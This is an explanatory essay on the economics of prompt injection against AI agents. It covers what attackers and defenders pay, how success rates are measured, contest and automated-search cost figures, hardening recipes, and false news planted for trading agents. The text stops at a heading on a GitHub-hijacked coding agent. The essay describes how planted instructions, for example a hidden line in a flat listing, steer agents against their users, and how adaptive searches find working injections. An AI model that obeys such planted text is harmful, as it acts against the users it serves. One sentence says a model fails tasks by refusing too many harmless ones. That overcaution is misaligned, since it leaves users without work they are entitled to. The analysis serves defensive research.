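# The economics of attacking and defending deployed AI agents

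## What do attackers and defenders of AI agents each have to pay for?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as sending email, opening web pages, running code or filling in forms, whereas a plain chatbot can only answer. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that the term has no settled definition but gives a similar working description, a system that uses external tools to carry out tasks for a user. Much of what agents read is written by strangers, and this text can make an agent act against its user's interests. How often attackers exploit this depends largely on how much an attack costs to build, how much money it brings in, and how much defenders spend to stop it.

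Suppose a tenant asks an agent to find a two-room flat near work. The agent opens forty listings, compares them and returns a shortlist. One broker has hidden an instruction in a listing for any agent that reads it to rank that flat first, whatever the user wanted. If the agent follows the instruction, the tenant gets a worse shortlist and never learns why. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses a similar example of a rigged apartment listing.

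The attack can work because of how agents run, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. The model receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, then writes a tool call such as "open this page", which ordinary software executes. The result, here the full text of the listing, is added to everything else in a single memory, from which the model writes its next step. Labels mark who wrote what, but nothing enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fix that flaw permanently because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model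 only predicts the next piece of text, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. If that is right, defenders will always have to spend something on it.

Prompt injection is text written by a third party that makes an agent follow that party's instructions instead of its user's. Some authors use the term more widely and call a user's own attack "direct" prompt injection. Jailbreaking means coaxing forbidden answers out of a chatbot. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) calls jailbreaking and prompt injection "fundamentally different problems". A jailbreaker needs no victim, because they query the chatbot themselves, see every reply and keep whatever comes out. A broker who plants instructions in a flat listing needs strangers whose agents open it, and earns nothing until some of those strangers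 ask for a viewing. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests does little against the broker, since recommending a flat is harmless and is exactly what the agent is for.

### What a success rate counts

A fixed attack replays the same text everywhere, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the target behaves. The distinction matters when someone reports that a defence works. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) replayed injections built against Google's Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, which Google had hardened (trained to resist injections). The share of test prompts on which they worked fell from 92% to 18%. The researchers then built new injections against the hardened model, and in the worse of two scenarios the best of these worked 94.6% of the time. Both models are old now, but the result still shows how hardening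 affects an attacker's costs. It destroyed most of the value of the attacker's existing injections and left the attacker to pay for a search for new ones.

"Attack success rate" needs similar care because researchers calculate it differently. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a public contest and divide successes by attempts, which gives rates from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Kurakin and colleagues measure the share of test scenarios in which an attacker finds a working attack before running out of tries (the attempt budget). Shi and colleagues take one finished injection and measure the share of unseen conversations in which it succeeds.

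The success rate per attempt can be much lower than the success rate per scenario for the same model. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, an attacker with 500 tries per scenario will break about 92% of the scenarios, assuming attempts are independent and scenarios are equally hard.

### The attacker's bill

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper about ordinary internet crime, Herley (2016) divides a criminal's work into choosing targets, attacking them and turning access into money, and complains that security research has mostly studied the attacking. Someone attacking AI agents incurs costs in roughly this order.

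1. Finding an injection that works (fixed). The broker pays for this once, however many agents later read the listing, until a patch forces a new search. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the work as repeated refinement, so most of the bill is for attempts. It can be small: Shi and colleagues needed less than $10 against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

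2. Making it reliable (mostly fixed). The text has to work on tenants the broker has never met, whose requests and budgets are unknown. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition had an easier job, since they could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would need separate reconnaissance. Where that means learning something about one particular victim, it becomes a cost per target.

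3. Delivering it (recurring, per target or per document). An email attack needs a message for every inbox, but one listing can reach thousands of agents. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which studies false news planted for AI trading agents, puts the cost of generating an item at under one cent and the cost of each extra victim at zero. Herley's earlier *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls such attacks scalable: their cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked.

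4. Collecting the gain (recurring, per success). Somebody has to answer the tenant's call and show the flat. In bank fraud this step is the bottleneck, according to Herley. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need intermediaries to pass the money on in a form that nobody can reverse, and each intermediary is good for one or two uses.

5. Being caught (partly fixed, partly growing with the number of targets). The expected cost is the chance of detection times whatever follows: a banned account, a useless injection, a prosecution. Some of the risk comes before there is any victim. David C points out that attackers will probably have to hone an injection, and that the failed tool calls along the way can give them away. Later the risk grows with reach, because, as Herley says, it is hard to reach millions of people without anyone noticing.

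### The defender's bill

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for defending an agent among the developers of the model, the companies that deploy it, the makers of its tools and the users, and all of them bear costs.

1. Hardening (fixed for each model version, and due again with the next). Shi and colleagues had to generate thousands of attacks, produce a correct response to each and train on the results. They found no noticeable damage to the model's other abilities, so the main expense is the work itself. OpenAI, writing about its browser agent Atlas, describes a continuing cycle of discovery and repair meant to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly".

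2. Screening (recurring, per document). A filter has to check all forty listings to catch the bad one. Of 41 published defences that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 33 need computation beyond the agent's own, and 18 of those lean on an additional language model. The slowest defence they tested roughly tripled the agent's running time.

3. Patching (recurring, per attack discovered). A patch stops a known attack, through a change in the application's code, in a filter or in the model. Filters are the quick option: OpenAI says that it can update its monitors rapidly to block a newly found attack.

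4. Handling reports (recurring, per report). Many companies attack their own systems, or hire others to do it, in order to find weaknesses. This is red-teaming, and OpenAI reports thousands of hours of it on prompt injection alone. It also runs a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Staff have to read the worthless reports as well as the good ones.

5. Lost usefulness (recurring, per task). This is easy to overlook because no one sends an invoice for it. A listing that says "book viewings through the form below" contains an instruction from a stranger, and a good agent should follow it. Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences cannot support tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads. Ten of the 41 need a person to step in, which costs the user time, and the Frontier Model Forum worries that people will click through confirmations without reading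 them.

6. Residual losses (recurring, per successful attack). Some injections will get through, and the victim's loss need not equal the attacker's gain. A broker may earn a few dollars from an enquiry that leaves a tenant overpaying for a year.

### When an attack pays

The search cost comes from a short formula:

> expected search cost per success = a / q

Here *a* is the cost of one attempt and *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. If one attempt in 200 works, the attacker needs 200 attempts on average. The formula assumes *q* stays constant. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, but a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the results, so *q* depends on who is attacking as well as the model.

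A working injection is only the start of a profitable attack. An attack pays, on average, when

> N × p × V > F + N × c

- *N* is the number of targets that the attack reaches.
- *p* is the chance of success per target.
- *V* is the attacker's gain from one success, after the cost of collecting it.
- *F* is the fixed cost: the search, the work on reliability, and any risk of being caught that does not depend on *N*.
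- *c* is the cost of delivery per target, including the extra risk that each target adds.

This is Herley's condition for internet crime, that average gain must exceed average cost, with both sides multiplied by the number of targets. Herley averages the gain over all attacks, including failures, and the argument depends largely on this. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. An attacker who knows it may occasionally get into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

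In this invented example, the broker earns $5 for each enquiry and pays the listing site 5 cents each time a tenant's agent opens the listing. The listing reaches 10,000 tenants' agents and fools 2% of them. Each attempt to find a working injection costs $1 and one in 200 works, so the search costs $200. Making the injection reliable costs another $100. The first row below shows the broker's position, and each later row changes one assumption.

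| Change | Gain (N × p × V) | Cost (F + N × c) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $800 | $200 |
| Hardening: one attempt in 500 works, so F rises to $600 | $1,000 | $1,100 | −$100 |
| The site charges 8 cents per opening (c) | $1,000 | $1,100 | −$100 |
| The site removes the listing after 5,000 tenants' agents have opened it (N) | $500 | $550 | −$50 |
| Screening cuts p to 1.5% | $750 | $800 | −$50 |
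| Enquiries earn only $3.50 (V) | $700 | $800 | −$100 |

Any of the five is enough, and none requires a perfect defence. Defenders can often lower *V* by limiting what a fooled agent can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares this to capping the refunds a customer-service worker can give.

However, the five are not equally effective against a broker who can reach many targets. In the first row, each target brings in 10 cents on average (*p* × *V*) and costs 5, so the broker needs 6,000 targets to recover the $300. Doubling *F* raises that to 12,000. A broker who can reach only 10,000 targets would then lose money, but one who can reach a million would still profit. Shi and colleagues worry most about this kind of attack, which is cheap to build and aimed at many users at once. If *c* rises to 10 cents or *p* falls to 1%, the average target brings in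 no more than it costs, so the broker can't recover the $300 by reaching more targets. Herley makes a similar point about an old proposal to put a small charge on every email. Any cost that grows in proportion to the number of targets takes away the advantage of scale.

This reasoning applies to attackers who want money. A spy or a vandal may value success by an amount no defender can estimate, and will accept losing money on an attack.

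### Three meanings of "cheaper"

People often say that attacking is cheaper than defending. They may mean that a successful attack costs less than preventing one, that attackers spend less in total than defenders, or that attacking is profitable. The first two can be true even when the broker loses money.

Suppose the company behind the agent screens every listing, and this halves the broker's success rate from 2% to 1%. With 10,000 tenants and forty listings each, the company screens 400,000 documents, which costs $1,000 at a quarter of a cent per document. The broker now spends $800 on 100 successes, or $8 each, while the company spends $1,000 to prevent another 100, or $10 each. Attacking is cheaper than defending, both per incident and in total, but the broker loses $300 because 100 enquiries bring in only $500.

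If the broker expects this and gives up, the attacker's spending drops to zero while the company still pays its $1,000. A comparison of total spending therefore makes the defence look worst when it has worked completely. The cost per incident prevented is also unreliable, because it depends on how many attackers the same defence stops. If nine other brokers were trying the same trick on the same scale, the same $1,000 of screening would prevent 1,000 successes, at $1 each.

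Whether the $1,000 is well spent depends on how much the victims would lose. If each misled tenant loses $50, screening out this one broker's 100 successes saves tenants $5,000, but the company that pays for the screening may receive none of that money.

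## How much does it cost to find an injection that works?

The broker in the invented example paid $1 per attempt and needed 200 attempts. Real figures come mainly from a public contest in which people competed for prizes, and from a study in which researchers recorded the cost of searching with software. Finding one working injection costs from under $1 to over $1,000, depending on the target and whether the total includes searches that found nothing.

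### What a public contest paid for

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with help from several AI developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, set up 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Contestants supplied one piece of text for the agent to read, such as a product review. To score, an injection usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

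Over about three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The prize pool was $40,000.

> 271,588 attempts / 8,648 successes = about 31 attempts per success
>
> $40,000 / 8,648 successes = about $4.63 in prizes per success

Models varied widely around this average. A success took about 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model (a 0.5% success rate), and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant (8.5%). If we spread the prize pool evenly over all attempts, each attempt cost the organisers 15 cents, so a success cost about $29 against Opus 4.5 and less than $2 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

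These are the organisers' costs, and the contestants' labour was worth a good deal more. The organisers fixed the prize pool in advance, so it would have been the same if people had made twice as many attempts. Contestants also enter for practice or reputation, so they may accept less money than a criminal would. If each attempt took one minute, the contest took about 4,500 hours of labour, and the prizes came to less than $9 an hour. (The 50 busiest contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or some 80 hours each at this pace.) At a wage of $50 an hour, an average success would cost $26 in labour, and a success against Opus 4.5 would cost $167. Both the minute and the wage are guesses, but each attempt would have to take only around ten seconds for labour at that wage to cost as little as the prizes.

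The contest's requirement to leave no sign of the attack raised the number of attempts needed. When contestants got Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, its reply also passed the judges only about 24% of the time, so an attacker who does not mind leaving traces would have needed roughly 50 attempts instead of 200. Two advantages that someone attacking a finished product lacks lowered the number: contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand, and the organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models.

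Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that contestants were not using up a limited stock of weaknesses. If they had been, each new success would have taken longer to find than the last, and an attacker's costs would have climbed. Instead, the average cost of a success was a fair guide to the cost of the next one, and doubling the budget bought about twice as many successes. The pattern also suggests that a developer would struggle to eliminate successful injections by fixing them one by one.

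We should not read too much into the straight line, though, because contestants could move to whichever model and scenario looked promising. An attacker who needs a particular agent to do a particular thing cannot switch targets in this way. The organisers also removed only exact duplicates, so a lightly reworded attack counted as a new success.

### How far one success goes

Some of those rewordings worked across many scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups containing 117 attacks in total. The largest had 63 attacks, all from one contestant, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Finding the first one took that contestant much more effort than reusing the idea for each of the other 62, and the average of 31 attempts combines both kinds of effort.

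The researchers also measured transfer, which is how often an attack found on one model works on another. They ran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on a smaller Claude model, Sonnet 4.5.

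The broker does not know which model a given tenant's agent runs on. But if the broker pays for 200 attempts against the most resistant model, the resulting text will probably also work on much of the rest of the market, so the search averages far fewer than 200 attempts per model. The broker cannot save money by practising on a weak model. Anyone can download Qwen3 VL and attack it in private, but those attacks are nearly useless against the strongest models. To find one that works on a strong model, the broker has to query that model on its developer's servers, where the developer might notice.

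Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and contestants sometimes adapted for one model what they had seen work on another, which makes transfer look easier than it would be for a newcomer. The totals also overstate how reliable the attacks were, because an attack often failed when the researchers repeated it on the model it had broken. Repeats worked comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the researchers could only put the success rate at 50% or better. An attacker who has found a successful injection may therefore have one that works only half the time, and have to spend more to make it reliable.

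Newer models have replaced the ones in the contest, and at least some are harder to break. In the transfer test, 45% of the sampled attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But that comparison uses old attacks, which have been a poor measure of security in the past.

### Why tests with fixed attacks misled

A fixed set of attacks is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and researchers often relied on one to show that a defence worked. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked published defences with searches that adapted to each one. According to Dziemian and colleagues, such attacks easily got past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. Four of the defences, all protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed in 89% to 99% of the test scenarios, compared with 100% for the model without any defence.

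A defender has to commit to a defence before the attacker acts, and the attacker can then study it. A test with fixed attacks reverses this order, because it measures the defence against an attacker who no longer spends anything on finding new attacks.

In *SecPO* (October 2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues found that an earlier training recipe, Meta-SecAlign, protected a model well against fixed attacks but gave little protection against an adaptive attacker. They used the recipe to harden Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small Alibaba model that anyone can download, and tested it on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Across 949 fixed test cases, the attack worked 26.9% of the time on the original model and 2.2% of the time on the hardened one. An adaptive attacker with 800 tries per scenario succeeded in 65 of 80 scenarios against the original model and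 63 against the hardened one.

The hardening was nearly worthless if judged by the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded. But an attacker also cares how long each success takes, and adaptive success rates can be misleading about that too.

### An automated search, priced in dollars

The most detailed cost data now available come from the same 80 scenarios, each of which combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. For each scenario, software searched for an injection that worked, using at most 800 queries. A query is one run of the agent's complete task with one candidate injection placed where the agent will encounter it. Chen and colleagues ran the search against five targets: unmodified Qwen3.6-27B, the same model with Meta-SecAlign, the same model with their own recipe (SecPO), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The queries and costs below are for successful searches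 only.

| Target | Scenarios broken | Mean queries | Mean cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 of 80 | 26 | $0.88 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 63 of 80 | 109 | $5.92 | $2.56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7 of 80 | 227 | $34.90 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 80 | 164 | $8.64 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 of 80 | 70 | $2.68 | $0.91 |

Meta-SecAlign protected only two scenarios, but it made the average successful injection almost seven times as expensive to find. SecPO protected most of the scenarios and raised the mean cost of the remaining successes to 40 times the undefended figure. That increase comes partly from more queries and partly from a higher price per query, which rose from about 3 cents to about 15 cents.

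The two commercial models differed widely in how hard they were to break. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost barely more to break than an undefended model that fits on one graphics card. GPT-5.5 withstood the attacks in 71 scenarios, about as many as the SecPO model, but the successful attacks on it were much cheaper, with half costing $1.44 or less. It seems to have had a few weaknesses that the search found quickly, and to have been hard to attack elsewhere.

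The set-up helps the attacker because the search had access to the user's request and the rest of the document, which an outside attacker usually can't see. It also helps the defender, because the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, now well behind the frontier, to write the candidate injections.

### Counting the searches that failed

An attacker also pays for searches that find nothing. Against the SecPO model, 73 of 80 searches failed, and the $34.90 excludes their cost. Chen and colleagues do not report that cost, but we can estimate it by assuming that every failed search used all 800 queries and that each query cost the same as in a successful search.

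For the model hardened with SecPO:

> cost per query: $34.90 / 227 = $0.154
>
> cost of one failed search: 800 × $0.154 = $123
>
> all 80 searches: (7 × $34.90) + (73 × $123) = about $9,200
>
> full cost per success: $9,200 / 7 = about $1,300

For the undefended model:

> cost per query: $0.88 / 26 = $0.034
>
> cost of one failed search: 800 × $0.034 = $27
>
> all 80 searches: (65 × $0.88) + (15 × $27) = about $460
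>
> full cost per success: $460 / 65 = about $7

These are estimates, and the first is uncertain because it is based on only seven successes. Chen and colleagues estimate that attacks on their model succeed in 3.6% to 17.2% of scenarios (95% confidence interval). That uncertainty alone means the full cost could be anywhere from about $3,300 (at 3.6%) to $630 (at 17.2%).

Hardening with SecPO multiplied the cost of a successful search by 40, but it multiplied the full cost, which includes failed searches, by about 185. Chen and colleagues report that a success against their model costs 5.9 times as much as one against the Meta-SecAlign version. With failures included, the ratio is closer to 75, so their figure understates the difference. The $7 for an undefended model is consistent with the search that Shi and colleagues ran against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10, although that search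 found an injection that worked across many conversations, which is worth more.

The broker earned 5 cents, after delivery costs, from each tenant's agent that opened the listing. At that rate, a $7 search pays for itself after 140 agents open the listing, and a $1,300 search after 26,000.

A sensible attacker would stop most searches well before 800 queries, though. Against GPT-5.5, five of the nine successes came within the first 29 queries. An attacker who gave up on every scenario after 29 queries would make at most 2,320 queries at about 5 cents each, spending $122 for five successes, or $24 per success. An attacker who never gives up early spends $340 per success. The last column below shows the cost per success for each target when every search stops at the median number of queries that a success took.

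| Target | Full cost per success, searches run to 800 queries | Full cost per success, searches stopped at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | $7 | $1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | $18 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | $1,300 | $300 |
| GPT-5.5 | $340 | $24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $6 | $2.50 |

Both columns are estimates, and the second relies on knowing where the median lies, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance. Still, it shows that breaking one of GPT-5.5 and the SecPO model might cost about twelve times as much as breaking the other, though the two look equally strong by success rate.

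Choosing targets well would save even more. If an attacker knew in advance which seven scenarios the attack would work in, the SecPO model would cost only $35 per success. No attacker can predict this perfectly, but one who will accept any victim and any goal can learn over time which ones tend to work, and will end up paying between $35 and $1,300 per success. An attacker who needs one specific action from one specific agent has roughly a 91% chance of spending $123 and getting nothing.

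The largest uncertainty is the price of the attacking software. Chen and colleagues also released a version of the search that uses much cheaper models. All 80 searches with this version would cost less than $200 in total, even if every one failed after 800 queries, compared with about $9,200 for nearly the same amount of searching with the original. If the cheaper version also broke seven scenarios, each success against the hardened model would cost less than $30. Chen and colleagues do not report how many it breaks, and a weaker attacking model may well break fewer. Until someone publishes that number, the ratios between targets are safer to rely on than the dollar amounts.

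### The defender's training bill

SecPO hardens a model by training it on example injections, making it more likely to answer the user and less likely to follow the injection. Each example includes a good reply that does the former and a bad reply that does the latter. Meta-SecAlign did this too, but Chen and colleagues identify two flaws in it.

One flaw lay in the training objective. To keep a model from losing its other abilities, the usual method penalises it for drifting away from its original behaviour. But the original behaviour, when the document contained an injection, was to obey the injection, so the penalty pulled the model back towards the very thing that training was supposed to remove. SecPO compares the model with something else:

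> target reply to the injected document = original model's reply to the clean document

The researchers can compute the right-hand side because they inserted the injections themselves and still have the clean versions.

The other flaw was that Meta-SecAlign trained only on weak, ready-made attacks. Chen and colleagues instead searched for a strong injection for each of their 19,157 training examples, making 240 tries per example against the model as it stood at that point in training. For the small Llama-3.1-8B, this took 288 chip-hours (18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200s). Reusing the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B took only 56 chip-hours (7 hours on 8 chips).

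They do not convert this into dollars. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour for an H200, the first run cost about $1,150 and the second about $220. The first run also called commercial models to write and score the injections. With 240 tries for each of 19,157 examples, it made roughly nine million calls, which would add about $9,000 at an assumed tenth of a cent per call. On these guesses, computing for the whole project cost around $10,000, excluding salaries. An attacker would pay about the same for eight successes at the full estimated price.

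The two sums are not really alike, because each attacker pays for their own search, while one round of training raises the price for all attackers. Chen and colleagues have also published their injections, so the next defender can skip the $9,000. Models trained with another hardening recipe let through 2.5 to 22.5 times fewer attacks when the recipe used this published data instead of its original data. Large developers train on attacks at a far greater scale, as OpenAI does with its automated attacker GPT-Red, but they keep their recipes private.

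On a separate test of instruction-following, an adaptive attacker with 800 tries broke the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B in 93.7% of cases. Training on the stronger injections, which is the expensive part, brought this down to 60.9%, and changing the objective as well brought it down to 13.3%. The new objective produced the larger part of the improvement on this model and needs practically no extra computing, so defenders can sometimes get more security without spending more.

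The hardened model was also about as useful as before. Its average score on six general tests went from 88.9% to 89.1%. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, it completed 71.7%, the same share as the undefended model. Defenders can't take this for granted. Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, completed only 70.0% of the same tasks, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to it refusing too many harmless ones. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%.

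Chen and colleagues assume that the agent receives labels that mark which text comes from the user and which from strangers, so their results do not apply to agents without such labels. They also trained and tested Qwen3.6-27B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, but most agents now run with it on.

### What the newest models cost to break

Developers now publish figures for some of their own models, usually in the safety reports, or system cards, released alongside them. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a test that Gray Swan built from attacks in its contests. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models and ran them in 37 scenarios. The results show the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

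| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. Against Fable 5.1, five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs, or about one in 1,400. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their sample of successful attacks against Opus 4.5, about one in 40 worked. The two sets of attacks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a drop of that size in under a year has probably made most of the attackers' older attacks useless against Fable 5.1.

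Gray Swan replayed fixed attacks, so its results don't show that finding a new attack on Fable 5.1 takes 1,400 attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* shows that defenses that stop fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 9 of 80 adaptive searches found an injection that worked.

Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, cites Anthropic's results for coding agents running on two somewhat older Claude models. Adaptive attackers, with 200 attempts per scenario, had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. If these are shares of attempts, a success took about 240 attempts against Fable 5 and 48 against Opus 4.8. If they are shares of scenarios, successful attempts were far rarer.

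An injection's chance of success depends as much on what the agent is doing as on which model it runs on. With 15 attempts, attackers got through to Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it was operating a computer through the screen, in 0.3% when it was coding and in none when it was using other tools. The gap was wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against it in a coding environment all failed. When it worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Attackers who have a choice will therefore look for agents that operate a computer through the screen, and a company that quotes only its coding figures understates the risk to those agents.

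The Opus 4.6 figures also show where the simple formula for search cost fails. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, 20 attempts would be enough about 98% of the time, but in more than a fifth of the cases even 200 were not enough. Some situations are easy to attack and others are close to impossible, so each failure is evidence that the attacker has picked a hard one and should try another. Contestants in the Gray Swan competition could do this, which may be why their successes kept rising in a straight line.

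Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists it at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. An attempt in which the agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would cost 20 cents. If Fable 5.2 resists old injections as well as Fable 5.1 did, an attacker who tried them at random would spend about $280 before one worked.

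## What turns a working injection into a profitable attack?

The search costs reported so far, from under $1 to over $1,000, are for finding an injection that works in a test. In most tests, the attacker can read the user's request, knows the agent's tools and sees how the agent responds. The test software also delivers the injection to the agent every time and counts a success as soon as the agent takes the wrong action. Someone attacking strangers usually has to guess the request, the tools and the response, find a way to deliver the injection, and then make money from the wrong action.

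### What the tests leave out

The broker who hides an instruction in a flat listing can't see what any tenant asked for, and doesn't know why when no enquiry comes. Perhaps no agent opened the listing, or one opened it and ignored the instruction, or one obeyed and the tenant didn't like the flat. The automated searches that Chen and colleagues priced got a result after every query and could use it to improve the text, whereas the broker may wait a week for an enquiry and learn very little if none comes.

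In the invented example, the listing earned an enquiry from 2% of the tenants' agents that opened it. That 2% might break down like this:

> 40% of agents run on a model that the injection can fool
>
> × 25% of tenants have a request that it suits
>
> × 40% of those cases end with the agent obeying
>
> × 50% of those tenants then enquire
>
> = 2%

A test measures only whether the agent obeys, which it does in 40% of cases, so the test would report an attack success rate (the share of runs in which the injection works) twenty times the broker's. Searching for a better text would help the broker less than the test suggests. Even a text that worked every time in the test would raise the broker's rate only to 5%, because the other three shares depend on the tenants and their agents.

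Criminals earn little from ordinary access to other people's computers, according to figures Herley collects in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. A network of hijacked machines that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Buyers paid around $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in rich countries. These prices are old, but they show why taking over a stranger's agent may be worth very little in itself.

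An attacker can try to raise the average payoff per attack by picking better victims. Herley shows that this is hard when good victims are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker must find a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. With agents, the features that matter most are whether the agent can spend money and whether it does so without asking, and outsiders usually can't see either.

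### When many victims use the same agent

Some of these costs fall if the agent is a popular product, because the attacker can become a customer. They can plant a page, ask their own copy of the agent to read it, and watch what happens. This teaches them much of what a tester knows, and they pay for it once, however many other customers the injection later reaches. They still have to guess what other customers ask for and what those customers have allowed their agents to do. An attacker can't practice this way on a company's private agent, and anything they learn about it applies to only one victim.

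Attacking more victims lowers the cost of delivering the injection to each one only if they all read the same thing, such as a listing or a news feed. It lowers the cost of collecting the gain only if one success gives access to many people, or if many small successes add up to something the attacker can collect at once, such as a movement in a share price.

A popular agent also has a single developer, who may notice an attacker practising and release a patch that protects every customer. An attacker can instead target a few people individually. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this works only if some victims are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are.

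### False news for trading agents

*Fake News, Real Crashes* studies an extreme case of shared reading, in which many AI agents trade shares based on one news feed. The attacker plants a false story, which differs from a prompt injection because it gives the agent bad evidence instead of new instructions. Prompt injections changed the agent's trading decision in 14% of runs on average, and false stories changed it in 62%. But both attacks reach the agent as text from a stranger, so the costs of delivery and collection are similar.

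The researchers assumed an attacker who could only post in public, couldn't see the agent's instructions, and had no money to trade with. They wrote false stories without trying them out on the agent, and two of these changed its decision every time on all 15 stocks tested, so finding a working story cost almost nothing. But stories written for one company rarely affected trades in another, so the attacker would need a new post for each stock.

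To see what the attack was worth, the researchers replayed two months of real share prices for six companies. They gave the agent $10,000 and let it borrow another $10,000.

| Item | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one false story | Less than $0.01 | Rough estimate |
| Reaching one more agent | $0 | Follows from the shared feed |
| Orders that one story induces, per agent | About $16,000 | Simulated trading |
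| Average effect of a single story | $30 (false good news) or $125 (false bad news) | Simulated trading |
| Profit from trading ahead of the agents | About $10 per agent | Calculated on paper |

The $30 and $125 appear to be changes in the victim's account, not the attacker's earnings. The $16,000 is the value of shares the agent bought or sold, so it isn't the attacker's earnings either, and it depends on how much money the owner entrusted to the agent.

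To make money, the attacker has to trade before the agents do, for example by buying shares and selling them once the agents have pushed up the price. At an estimated $10 per agent, a single agent isn't worth attacking. With 10,000 agents on the same feed, the same post would trigger $160 million of orders and might earn $100,000. But that attacker needs capital, a brokerage account and fast trading, all of which the study's attacker lacks. The $10 therefore can't be weighed against the study's near-zero attack cost, because anyone able to collect the money would have much higher costs. A brokerage account would also link the attacker to suspiciously well-timed trades, which existing rules on market manipulation cover. The study doesn't estimate how many agents it would take to justify these costs and risks.

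The victims' gains and losses had little to do with what the attacker might earn. Repeated false good news left the simulated accounts $1,309 better off on average, mainly because one stock rose sharply, while repeated false bad news left them $309 worse off. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model. The researchers also tried five of the strongest attacks on GPT-5, which has been superseded too, and it changed its decision in 45% of runs.

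### A coding agent hijacked through GitHub

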